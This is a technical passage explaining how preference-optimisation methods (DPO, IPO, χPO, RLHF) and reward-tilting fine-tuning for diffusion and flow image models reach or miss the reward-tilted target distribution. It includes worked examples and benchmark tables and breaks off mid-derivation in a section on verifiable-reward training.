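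The comparisons also have to cover the possible replies. If every comparison is between replies B and C, any model that makes C 1.36 times as likely as B minimises the loss, including one that gives reply A 95% of the time. RLHF rules such models out because its KL penalty applies to everything the model generates. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) constructs a case in which a DPO solution assigns probability to an answer that the base model never produces, which the KL penalty forbids.

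For the same reason, DPO can make the chosen replies less likely. Lowering the probabilities of both replies in a pair by the same factor leaves h unchanged, and the lost probability can go to replies that nobody compared.

The network must be able to represent the tilted distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of what can happen when it cannot. There are three answers, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the base model gives each equally often. The model has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities for the three answers are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the first answer's probability always lowers the second's.

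Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3. To match them, DPO has to make θ positive, which suppresses answer 2, the best one. At β = 1 the results are roughly:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 2 | 0 | |
| Base model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

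DPO makes the model worse here, even with unlimited data and a base model that covers every answer. If most comparisons were between answers 1 and 2, DPO would move θ in the right direction. Its outcome therefore depends on which pairs people compared, whereas RLHF with an accurate reward model can take all three answers into account.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each training reply. The offsets absorb the part of the reward that the network cannot represent, and a constraint keeps them from changing the model that RLHF would choose, at least for small departures from p. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Accuracy was 25% for the base model, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead,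 DPO reached 47% and AuxDPO 52%. The gains are consistent with the theory, but they do not prove that limited capacity caused DPO's errors, because the offsets may also reduce overfitting.

### When one answer always wins

If every labeller prefers x to y, no finite reward gap fits the data. The loss −log logistic(β h) keeps falling as h grows, and approaches zero only as y's probability does. Azar and colleagues point out that this happens at every β. A larger β only reduces the h needed to reach a given loss. A loss of 0.01, for example, requires h to be 46 at β = 0.1 and 4.6 at β = 1.

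A few labellers will often all agree, even though preferences in the wider population are rarely unanimous. If 80% of people prefer x, three labellers will all choose it 51% of the time. Many datasets have only one judgement per pair, so every pair in them is unanimous.

A reward model trained on the same data also has no finite optimum. Azar and colleagues argue that this affects RLHF less because reward models underfit in practice, partly because developers regularise them. If the fitted reward gap is 3, the KL penalty works as intended, and the tilt multiplies the odds of x by about 20 at β = 1 but only by 1.35 at β = 10. DPO would give the same odds if training stopped when β h reached 3, but its loss doesn't set that stopping point. In practice, the learning rate, the number of steps and the need for one network to fit many pairs limit how far β h grows.

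Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward with a win rate, the probability that a reply beats a random reply from some fixed comparison distribution. The optimum is again a tilt:

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp( win rate of x / β )

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the tilt can change the odds between two replies by at most a factor of e^(1/β). The loss for each comparison is

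( h − 1/(2β) )²

which has its minimum at a finite h even when the same reply always wins. With two equally likely answers, one of which always beats the other, the win rates are 3/4 and 1/4 (an answer beats itself half the time). IPO gives the better answer a probability of 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1. DPO's optimum is 1 in all three cases.

They also trained small models, rather than language models, on toy problems with three answers, one comparison for each pair and a consistent ranking. DPO converged to always giving the top-ranked answer at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the base model when β was large.

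*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for setting the same target gap for every pair, whether the choice was easy or hard. The criticism is fair for isolated pairs with one label each, but where labellers disagree about the same or similar pairs, the opposing targets average to a smaller gap. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between two replies' probabilities and not how far each one moves from the base model, so the coverage problem remains.

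*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses how the optimum also depends on the replies used for comparison. Suppose preferences in the five-reply model follow Bradley–Terry. Against reply A, D wins 95.3% of the time and E wins 98.2%, so at β = 0.1 IPO multiplies E's odds over D by only 1.3. Against reply D, D wins 50% of the time and E wins 73.1%, so the factor is 10. Under RLHF with the true rewards, the target would not depend on the comparison replies.

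### A penalty that grows faster for rare replies

Even with finite rewards, the KL penalty can be too weak. A reward learned from the base model's replies is least reliable for replies the base model rarely gives, yet making those replies much more likely adds little to the KL divergence, because it grows only with the logarithm of q/p. Raising one reply's probability from one in a million to 10% adds about 1.1 nats.

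Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which, up to constants, is the average of q/p itself under q. For the same change, that average is about 10,000. They chose this divergence because it limits how far errors in the reward can carry over to a new model. If e(x) is the error in the learned reward, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

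E_q[ |e(x)| ] ≤ √( E_q[ q(x)/p(x) ] ) × √( E_p[ e(x)² ] )

The last factor is the typical error on the base model's own replies, and the training data keep this error small. The factor before it is the square root of the chi-squared penalty.

χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing log(q/p) with q/p + log(q/p). The logarithm is still needed because the chi-squared penalty alone can drive some probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula for the reward no longer holds. If rewards range from 0 to R, the new optimum can multiply a reply's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under the KL penalty alone. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

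They illustrate the difference with four answers. One is safe and familiar, with a reward of 0.5. Two are rare, and the learner knows that one has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. The fourth is common and has a reward of 0. If the data happen to contain neither rare answer, the learner has to guess. In one version of the example, a wrong guess has these results at β = 0.2:

| | Safe | Rare, wrongly thought good | Rare, actually good | Common and bad | True average reward |
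|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| KL penalty | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| KL and chi-squared | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

Tuning β raises the KL penalty's result to at most about 0.34, which doesn't close the gap. After a right guess, however, the KL penalty would give 0.75 and the combined penalty only 0.50. The chi-squared term protects against a wrong guess but also removes much of the gain from a right one.

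Huang and colleagues prove that χPO competes with any model whose replies the data cover well, while the known guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered model that DPO could produce. The χPO bound assumes that the network can represent the new optimum. It also includes a factor of exp(2R), which is about 22,000 when R is 5, so the guarantee is weak for rewards with a wide range.

### Comparisons with online training

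Standard DPO is an offline method, because it learns from a fixed set of replies. RLHF is usually online, with the model generating new replies as it trains. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on summarisation:

| Task and measure | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, wins against human-written ones | 61% | 57% |
| Reddit summaries, head to head | 58% | 42% |
| News summaries, without training on news | 36% | 26% |

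GPT-4 judged the first and last rows, and people judged the middle one. In a separate sentiment experiment, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO was given the true reward. The two methods have the same optimum, so this is evidence that PPO did not reach it. PPO might have done better with better tuning.

Later comparisons were less favourable to DPO. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) reports that two of them showed PPO ahead by an average of about 1% when both methods learned from the same data, and about 10% when PPO had a near-perfect reward model.

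Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both the online and offline methods to isolate the effect of online sampling. They relabelled four public preference datasets using an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter model directly on these labels. The online method used the same labels to train a preference model of that size, which then judged new replies during training. They compared the results at equal KL divergence from the starting model.

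Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets, with the largest gaps on summarisation and helpfulness. The comparison covered several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline method but only one configuration for the online method, so tuning does not explain the online method's lead. The comparison did not equalise compute, and online training uses more of it.

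Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- **Wider coverage.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained offline on them. This barely helped, except on one dataset of chatbot conversations.
- **Better replies.** They trained offline on pairs from the final, much stronger online model. The win rate stayed low.
- **Better judgement.** Used as a judge of the original pairs, the offline model was right 60–70% of the time and the online model less than half the time, yet the online model wrote better replies.
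- **Model size.** Larger models did not remove the gap.

The results fit the weakness in the loss described above. A pairwise loss does not constrain the probability of replies that were never compared, so an offline model can drift toward bad ones without correction. An online model soon generates those replies, and the preference model gives them low scores. Shuffled data from another run cover the replies that run's model drifted toward, which may not be the ones the new model drifts toward. Consistent with this, the probability of the winning replies in the original data fell during training, most clearly in the offline runs. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward.

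### When the two methods reach different models

Sampling is only one source of difference. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and ask which method achieves the higher value of J under the true reward. The answer depends on what each network can represent:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
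|---|---|---|
| **Language model can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Language model cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

An inaccurate reward model harms only RLHF, because DPO does not use one. A limited language model harms DPO more, because RLHF can still search for the best model within those limits. Generating new preference pairs online does not always fix this problem. In a test of these predictions with GPT-2-large on a safety dataset, RLHF did better than online DPO when half of the language model's layers were frozen, and online DPO did better when most of the reward model's layers were frozen instead.

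A small reward model is not necessarily weaker than a larger language model, because its task is easier. It scores a finished reply, whereas a language model has to choose each token according to the rewards of everything that might follow. DPO therefore has to learn the soft value function from the previous section as well as the reward, and that function can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

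This also affects how much data each method needs. Shi and colleagues analyse a two-token task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error scales as k log(d)/n, and DPO's as d/n. They cite a measurement in which 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features mattered. At those percentages, with 4,096 features and ignoring constants, RLHF would need between a third and two thirds as many comparisons as DPO. This reduction is useful but not enormous, and the estimator that achieves it is hard to compute. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separately trained reward model learned preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

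## Image models: why a KL penalty on the sampling path can miss the target

RLHF and DPO need the probability that a model assigns to a complete reply. For an image model, the probability of a complete image is intractable, so developers instead penalise changes to the process that turns noise into an image. The model that maximises reward minus this penalty can differ from the reward-tilted distribution, depending on how the process uses randomness.

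### From noise to image

A flow-matching model learns from mixtures of noise and real images. Let x be an image and z an array of the same size, filled with independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For a time t between 0 and 1, the mixture is

x_t = (1 − t) z + t x

The mixture x_t is pure noise z at t = 0 and the finished image x at t = 1, and it moves in the direction x − z in between. The network takes only x_t and t as input and learns to predict this direction. Many pairs of noise and image produce the same mixture, so the best prediction is the average direction over all of them. This prediction is the velocity, v(x_t, t). To generate an image, the program draws new noise and takes small steps along the velocity until t reaches 1. Diffusion models usually learn to predict the noise in the mixture instead, but a simple formula converts one prediction into the other.

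The steps can also be random. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) gives a general way to add noise of strength σ(t) at each step and adjust the velocity to compensate, so that the distribution at every t stays the same. One trained network therefore provides a family of samplers with the same output distribution. Flow-matching models usually run with σ = 0, so the starting noise fully determines the image.

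The probability of a finished image is hard to compute whether or not the sampler's steps are random. If they are, each step follows a normal distribution, but many paths can end at the same image, so the image's probability is an integral over all of them. If they aren't, only one path leads to each image, but the calculation requires the determinant of a matrix with a row and a column for every number in the image. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* that some developers therefore drop the KL penalty, while others apply it to the path.

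### Penalising the whole path

A path is the full sequence of intermediate images, from the starting noise to the finished picture. Suppose the fine-tuned and base models start from the same noise and use the same σ(t). At each step, both draw the next image from normal distributions with the same spread but different centres. The KL divergence between two such distributions is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance. Adding up the steps gives

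KL(paths of q || paths of p) = average over q's paths of ½ ∫ |u(x_t, t)|² dt

where u is the change in the direction of the step, divided by σ(t). This is easy to compute, because it only requires running both networks on the same intermediate images and comparing their outputs.

The chain rule for KL divergence relates this quantity to the one in the original objective:

KL(paths) = KL(finished images) + average KL(earlier steps, given the finished image)

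The last term is never negative, so the path divergence is an upper bound on the divergence between finished images. Passaro and colleagues object that a model can be penalised for taking different sampling paths even if its output distribution hasn't changed.

That alone would not move the optimum. If training could reweight entire paths, including their starting noise, the best solution would multiply every path's probability by exp(r(x)/β)/Z. All paths to the same image would get the same factor, so the last term would be zero and the finished images would follow p_β. But training normally doesn't change the distribution of the starting noise, because the sampler draws the noise from a standard normal distribution before the network runs.

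### The initial value function bias

Let p(x | z) be the distribution of images that the base sampler makes from a given starting noise z. If the distribution of z cannot change, the penalised objective splits into a separate problem for each z, just as RLHF splits into a separate problem for each prompt. The solution is

q(x | z) = p(x | z) exp(r(x)/β) / Z(z)

where Z(z) is the average of exp(r/β) over the images that the base sampler makes from z. Averaging over the starting noise gives the distribution of finished images:

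q(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) × ( average of 1/Z(z) over the starting noise that leads to x )

The last factor makes this distribution differ from the reward-tilted one. It lowers the probability of images whose starting noise tends to produce high rewards. This training cannot make good starting noise more common, just as RLHF cannot make easy prompts more common. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the problem initial value function bias, because log Z(z) is the soft value function at the start of the path.

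Suppose the base model makes two equally common clusters of images, with rewards of 0 and log 4, and β is 1. The tilt multiplies the second cluster's share by 4 and then rescales, which gives shares of 20% and 80%. Suppose also that the starting noise fully determines which cluster an image belongs to. Z(z) is 1 for noise that leads to the first cluster and 4 for noise that leads to the second, so the factor 1/Z(z) cancels the tilt. The fine-tuned model still produces images from each cluster half the time. Its score J, computed on the finished images, is 0.69, compared with 0.92 for the tilt.

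The bias shrinks as the starting noise loses its influence. Suppose half of the starting noise favours each cluster, but the sampler follows that preference only some of the time:

| How often the base sampler produces the favoured cluster | Share of the high-reward cluster after training |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 70% | 77% |
| 50% | 80% |

With a fully deterministic sampler, the image depends only on the initial noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning with a KL penalty on the sampling path then has no effect.

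In *Fine-tuning of continuous-time diffusion models as entropy-regularized control* (2024), Uehara, Zhao and colleagues also identified the bias. They corrected it by learning a new distribution for the starting noise as well. This recovers the reward-tilted distribution, but it requires a second generative model and solving two control problems.

### A sampler that forgets its starting noise

The last row of the table suggests a simpler remedy. If the finished image is independent of the starting noise, Z(z) is the same for every z and the extra factor disappears when the probabilities are rescaled. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a sampler memoryless. For the mixture defined above, their memoryless noise schedule is

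σ(t) = √( 2(1 − t)/t )

The noise strength is about 9.9 at t = 0.02, 1.4 at t = 0.5 and 0.5 at t = 0.9, and it falls to zero at the end. This schedule adds enough noise early on to remove all dependence on the starting point, and too little later to degrade the image.

Other schedules can also erase the starting noise, but the team proves that only the memoryless schedule lets the developer change the sampler after training. A model fine-tuned with it can run with σ = 0 and still follow the tilted distribution. The original diffusion sampler, DDPM, is already memoryless, but the deterministic samplers that have largely replaced it are not, so trainers have to switch schedules for fine-tuning. In practice they also shift the schedule slightly, because the formula divides by zero at t = 0.

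### Adjoint Matching step by step

The memoryless schedule makes the tilted distribution the optimum, and developers then need an algorithm to reach it. Let V(x_t, t) be the soft value function, the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the images that the base sampler would make from x_t. The best velocity is

v*(x_t, t) = v_base(x_t, t) + ½ σ(t)² ∇V(x_t, t)

so fine-tuning should push each intermediate image in the direction that most improves its prospects. The gradient ∇V is hard to estimate directly, because a few very good images can dominate the exponential average.

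Adjoint Matching, the algorithm that gives the paper its title, replaces this with a regression problem:

1. Generate a batch of paths from the current model, using the memoryless schedule.
2. For each finished image, compute the gradient of r/β, which gives the change to the image that would raise the reward fastest.
3. Carry this gradient backward along the path. At each step, use the base model's derivatives to work out how a small change at the earlier time would alter the later image. Call the result g_t.
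4. Set v_base + ½σ(t)² g_t as the target velocity at each point on the path, and measure the squared error of the current model's velocity.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the error, then repeat with new paths.

This works because the average of g_t over the tilted paths through a point is exactly ∇V at that point. Early in training, the paths come from the wrong distribution, so the targets are wrong too. But the targets change as the model changes, and the team proves that the model matches its targets only at the optimum.

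We can check the method on an "image" of a single number. Let the base distribution be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, let the reward be the number itself, and set β to 1. The tilted distribution is then normal with mean 1 and variance 1. Carrying the gradient backward gives g_t = t/(t² + (1 − t)²), so the correction to the velocity is (1 − t)/(t² + (1 − t)²), which equals 1 at t = 0 and t = 1/2, and 0 at t = 1. Adding this correction to the base velocity gives exactly the velocity of a flow model trained on the tilted distribution.

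Differentiating through the whole simulation would be more direct, but it uses a lot of memory and is often unstable. Another approach gives sampled paths importance weights, whose variance grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Adjoint Matching avoids both problems. It also saves computation by sending the gradient back through the base model instead of the current one, leaving out terms that average to zero at the optimum.

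The method needs a differentiable reward. It would also learn slowly from a reward that is flat within each cluster, like the one in the two-cluster example, because almost every gradient would be zero.

### Comparison with methods that anchor less

Black and colleagues introduced an earlier method, DDPO, in 2023. It treats each denoising step as an action and trains the model with a form of PPO. It needs the reward's value but not its gradient, and it has no KL penalty. DPOK, which Fan and colleagues introduced the same year, adds a KL penalty on the sampling path, so its optimum is the reward-tilted distribution only if the sampler is memoryless.

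ReFL and DRaFT use the reward's gradient directly. ReFL predicts the finished image from a partly denoised one and adjusts the weights to raise the prediction's reward. DRaFT-K differentiates through the last K sampling steps. Neither objective includes the base model, so users have to stop training early to limit drift from it.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues compared several of these methods by fine-tuning a text-to-image flow model for roughly equal amounts of time. The reward was λ times the score from ImageReward, a model of human preferences, so λ corresponds to 1/β. They used 40,000 training prompts in each of three runs and tested each run on 1,000 others. With σ = 0 at test time, the results were:

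| Method | Match to prompt (ClipScore) | Human preference (HPSv2) | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.32 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| DPO for diffusion models | 27.77 | 17.30 | 54.11 |
| ReFL | 30.06 | 23.06 | 32.69 |
| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.07 | 24.06 | 36.53 |
| Differentiating the full simulation, λ = 12,500 | 29.28 | 19.73 | 53.36 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 31.41 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
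| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

Adjoint Matching at λ = 12,500 and DRaFT-1 have nearly the same preference score, but Adjoint Matching's images are much more varied. Differentiating the full simulation uses the same objective and noise schedule as the method in the last row, so its lower scores reflect slower training rather than a different target.

The table doesn't show that any model reached the tilted distribution. At λ = 12,500, if two images are equally likely under the base model and their ImageReward scores differ by 0.01, the tilt makes the higher-scoring one e¹²⁵ times as likely. Yet raising λ from 1,000 to 12,500 reduced diversity only from 43 to 37, so training probably stopped far short of the optimum. A one-dimensional test gives better evidence about the target, because training there reproduced the tilted distribution with the memoryless schedule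 but not with constant noise.

Anil and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found a way to apply a penalty to the finished images without computing their probabilities. Their method, GRAFT, generates images from the base model, keeps the better ones and trains on them with the ordinary loss. Acceptance depends on the finished image, not on its sampling path, so the accepted images follow an exactly tilted distribution with no bias from the starting noise. For example, keeping the best K of M images corresponds to a tilt in which the reward depends on each image's rank. As with any rejection sampling, a strong tilt rejects most of the samples.

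Another variant fine-tunes only the early part of the denoising process and lets the base model finish the sample. A partly denoised sample is less informative about the final reward, but its distribution is simpler to learn. For generated molecules with a reward of 1 if stable and 0 otherwise, the variance of the reward given the current state was 0.134 at the start, 0.131 halfway through and 0.085 three quarters of the way through. On Stable Diffusion v2, this variant scored 8.8% higher than the base model on a measure of how well images match their prompts, a larger gain than policy-gradient methods achieved.

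### Tilting the noise of few-step generators

Many recent generators turn noise into an image in one to four steps. Developers usually make them by distillation, training a fast model to imitate a slow one. These generators are deterministic or nearly so, which leaves no long random path to penalise. We can instead keep the generator fixed and change the noise that goes into it.

Write g(z) for the image that the generator makes from z, and n(z) for the standard normal density. The tilted noise distribution is

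n_β(z) = n(z) exp( r(g(z))/β ) / Z

To find the probability of an image x, add up the probabilities of all the noise that produces it. Each of these has the same reward, r(x), so the exponential factor comes outside the sum:

Σ n_β(z) = ( exp(r(x)/β) / Z ) × Σ n(z) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where both sums cover every z with g(z) = x. For continuous images, integrals over small regions replace the sums. The output distribution is exactly p_β. In the two-cluster example, noise that leads to the high-reward cluster becomes four times as likely relative to the rest, and the shares become 20% and 80%.

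Working with noise also makes the KL penalty easier to handle, because the density of the original noise is known. The divergence between two noise distributions is at least as large as the divergence between the resulting image distributions. At the optimum the two divergences are equal, so penalising the noise does not distort the target.

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, trained a small add-on network to compute a correction f(z) for each noise sample. The generator then receives z + f(z). The exact divergence of the corrected noise from the original is

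KL = average of ½|f(z)|² + trace(J) − log |det(I + J)|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. They keep only the first term, on the grounds that the other two nearly cancel when f changes slowly with z. However, the error can add up over many dimensions. If f can change by up to a tenth as much as z does, their bound on the error is about 54 nats for a noise array of 10,000 numbers.

The omission can also change the optimum. Suppose z is a single number, g(z) = z, the reward is −x²/2, and β is 1. The reward-tilted distribution has variance 1/2, but the best correction under the simplified penalty is f(z) = −z/2, which gives variance 1/4. For this correction, the simplified penalty is 0.125 nats, while the true divergence is 0.318 nats.

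The method nevertheless worked well in practice. GenEval tests whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. On the generator SANA-Sprint, Eyring and colleagues compared the corrections with fine-tuning the generator directly on the same combination of four rewards:

| Sampling steps | Base model | Direct fine-tuning | Noise correction |
|---|---|---|---|
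| 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Searching for good noise separately for each image reached 0.81 with one sampling step, but took 30 seconds per image instead of 0.3. In the comparison with direct fine-tuning, some of the advantage may come from having a usable penalty, because a KL penalty on the generator's output would be intractable.

Their method needs the gradient of the reward, whereas Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, use only its value. For each noise sample, they try several random variations on a predicted correction, compare the rewards, and shift the prediction toward the better variations. They also rescale the corrected noise to its original length. They prove that the KL divergence is at most a multiple of the average squared correction, so their penalty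 never understates the divergence.

On SDXL-Turbo, the method raised ImageReward from 0.76 to 1.02, compared with 0.94 for the gradient-based corrections of Eyring and colleagues. Keeping the best of 800 images reached 1.20, and drawing 50 corrected images reached 1.44. On GenEval, the two correction methods scored 0.70 and 0.71. The base model scored 0.67 in this test but 0.70 in the earlier paper, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

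Kim and colleagues also applied the method to protein backbones. A backbone counts as designable if software can find an amino-acid sequence that it predicts will fold into nearly the same shape. Checking this requires several other programs and provides no gradient. The corrections raised the share of designable backbones from 15% to 31% for a smaller generator and from 29% to 42% for a larger one. Searching separately for each protein gave 28% and 40% after 480 checks per protein. The corrected backbones were slightly more similar to one another than the originals were.

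*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* trains a second flow model to produce the tilted noise instead of correcting each noise sample. On a four-step text generator, this noise model raised the probability that a text was about the requested topic from 0.14 to 0.94, while keeping fluency and variety close to the base model's. Keeping the best of 64 texts reached 0.96 but took 84 times as long. In a protein test, direct fine-tuning with Flow-GRPO left no designable backbones, while the noise model kept many and reached a higher reward.

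The exactness result applies only to the ideal noise distribution, which all three methods approximate. None of them can produce an image that the generator cannot make from some input. The reward-tilted distribution has the same limit, so this is a drawback only if the base model lacks good outputs.

### Moving samples instead of reweighting them

The simplified penalty of Eyring and colleagues charges for the distance each noise sample moves. Mammadov and colleagues argue for this kind of penalty in its own right. They begin with the path that an image would take under the base flow and charge for the effort of steering it elsewhere. The cost of getting from z to x is

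c(z, x) = the smallest possible value of ½ ∫ |dx_t/dt − v_base(x_t, t)|² dt

over all paths from z to x. Training maximises the average reward, multiplied by λ, minus this cost. They call the result Wasserstein tilting, after the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

The objective can be optimised separately for each starting noise z, by sending it to the image x that maximises λr(x) − c(z, x). This Wasserstein tilt moves individual images, whereas an ordinary tilt keeps the clusters in place and changes their shares. In the two-cluster example at λ = 1, an image in the low-reward cluster moves to the other cluster only if c for that move is less than log 4. The shares therefore stay at 50% each if the clusters are far enough apart, and the low-reward cluster disappears if they are close enough. The ordinary tilt gives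 the low-reward cluster 20% and the high-reward cluster 80% at any distance.

Which behaviour is better depends on the purpose. If the base model's images are varied but slightly flawed, a Wasserstein tilt could fix the flaws and keep the variety by moving each image a little. An ordinary tilt has to put more weight on images that are already free of flaws. But a Wasserstein tilt may also produce images that the base model would almost never make, and a learned reward is least reliable on those images. It also lacks the Bayesian interpretation, because it does not condition the base model on anything.

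Mammadov and colleagues train with a flow map, a network that jumps between any two times on a path in one evaluation. On text-to-image generation, they needed up to 280 times less computation to match the reward of methods that don't use reward gradients, and up to 47 times less to match methods that do. Their model's quality was similar at four steps and at 50. Because the flow map produces each training sample with little computation, we can't tell from these results how much the new penalty contributed to the reduction.

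They also prove that their objective is the limit of the one behind Adjoint Matching as the noise shrinks to zero, after suitable rescaling. Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, reached the same kind of objective by removing the randomness from Adjoint Matching. They acknowledge that their version does not produce the exact tilted distribution. In the one-number example, it shifts the mean by π/2, about 1.57, instead of 1. A heavier penalty would correct that shift, but no penalty weight gives the right distribution in the two-cluster example when the clusters are far apart.

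Their reason for the change is speed, since the sampler no longer has to cope with the enormous early noise of the memoryless schedule. They also carry the gradient back through only the last few steps, and they allow penalties that grow with a higher power of the correction than its square. They tested the method on FLUX.2-Klein, a text-to-image model with 4 billion parameters, using HPSv2 as the reward. Coverage and recall measure how much of the base model's range of images survives:

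| Method | HPSv2 | Coverage | Recall | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.290 | | | |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.458 | 0.080 | 0.010 | 24.7 |
| ReFL-5 | 0.466 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 24.1 |
| Deterministic, all 20 steps, squared penalty | 0.382 | 0.262 | 0.106 | 345.5 |
| Deterministic, last step, squared penalty | 0.413 | 0.376 | 0.129 | 32.2 |
| Deterministic, last step, fourth power | 0.449 | 0.204 | 0.037 | 32.2 |
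| Deterministic, last step, sixth power | 0.470 | 0.139 | 0.012 | 32.2 |

The squared penalty preserves far more of the base model's diversity than DRaFT or ReFL, but gives a lower reward. With a sixth-power penalty, the reward matches ReFL's and most of the advantage in recall disappears, although coverage is still about three times as high.

A test on a smaller model suggests that shortening the backward pass matters more than removing the randomness. When Guo and colleagues backpropagated through only the last ten of 50 steps, the random and deterministic versions scored 0.319 and 0.316 on HPSv2. When they backpropagated through all 50, the scores were 0.279 and 0.290.

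### Penalties on the finished images

A penalty can also act on the output distribution without using KL divergence. Passaro and colleagues keep a penalty on changes in velocity and add a second penalty, R(q), on differences between the sets of finished images. R can be any convex measure they can estimate from samples, so they don't need to compute the probability of an image.

One of their choices is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares distances within and between two sets of samples. Its effect on training is the same as adding a bonus to each image's reward:

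bonus(x) = (average distance from x to the fine-tuned model's other images) − (average distance from x to the base model's images)

The first term rewards images that differ from the rest of the model's output, and the second penalises those that stray from the base model. If λ is now the weight on this bonus, the optimum is still a tilt,

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp( ( r(x) + λ bonus(x) ) / β )

but the bonus depends on q itself. Nobody can write down the answer in advance, so the training program recomputes the bonus from each new batch of images. They also tried a bonus based on DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity, which only pushes the model's images apart.

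They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval and compared models at the same reward, which makes the results easier to interpret than in most of the studies above. The baseline, RAM, penalises only changes in velocity. The first checkpoints to reach a GenEval score of 0.96 had these averages over three runs:

| Method | Distance from base images (lower is closer) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
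| RAM, β = 2 | 119.9 | 0.174 |
| With MMD bonus, β = 2 | 110.8 | 0.196 |
| With DreamSim bonus, β = 2 | 114.5 | 0.225 |

No other setting of β let RAM reach 0.96 in every run. At a score of 0.95, RAM with β = 3 came much closer to the MMD bonus, with a distance of 113.2 and a diversity of 0.184, compared with 111.2 and 0.200. The gap in distance is smaller than the variation between runs, and the gap in diversity slightly exceeds that variation. The DreamSim bonus was still clearly more diverse, at 0.218.

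The bonuses added 3% to 9% to the time per training step. Even the most diverse fine-tuned model scored well below the base model's diversity of 0.302.

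## Models trained against a pass/fail check

A program can check some outputs, for example by comparing the final number in a mathematics solution with the known answer, running code against tests, or verifying a formal proof line by line. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it is now a standard way to improve the reasoning of language models. The reward is usually 1 for an output that passes and 0 for one that fails.

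### The filtered model

With only two reward values, the tilt has a simple form. Write s for the base model's pass rate on a prompt. The tilt multiplies the probability of every passing output by e^(1/β) and leaves the failing ones alone before rescaling, so

Z = (1 − s) + s e^(1/β)

and a passing output x ends up with probability

p_β(x) = p(x) / ( s + (1 − s) e^(−1/β) )

As β falls to zero, so does e^(−1/β), so each passing output's probability approaches p(x)/s and each failing output's approaches zero. This limit is the filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on passing the check. Rejection sampling draws from it exactly, but is slow when the base model's pass rate s is small.

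Suppose replies C, D and E in the five-reply model pass and A and B fail. The base pass rate is 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.20, and the filtered model gives C 75% of the time, D 20% and E 5%. At every positive β, the tilted distribution keeps C, D and E in the same proportions to one another.

At β = 0, every distribution over C, D and E is equally good. To see how a small penalty breaks the tie, let f be the filtered model and let q be any model that always passes. Since p(x) = s f(x) for every passing output,

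KL(q || p) = KL(q || f) − log s

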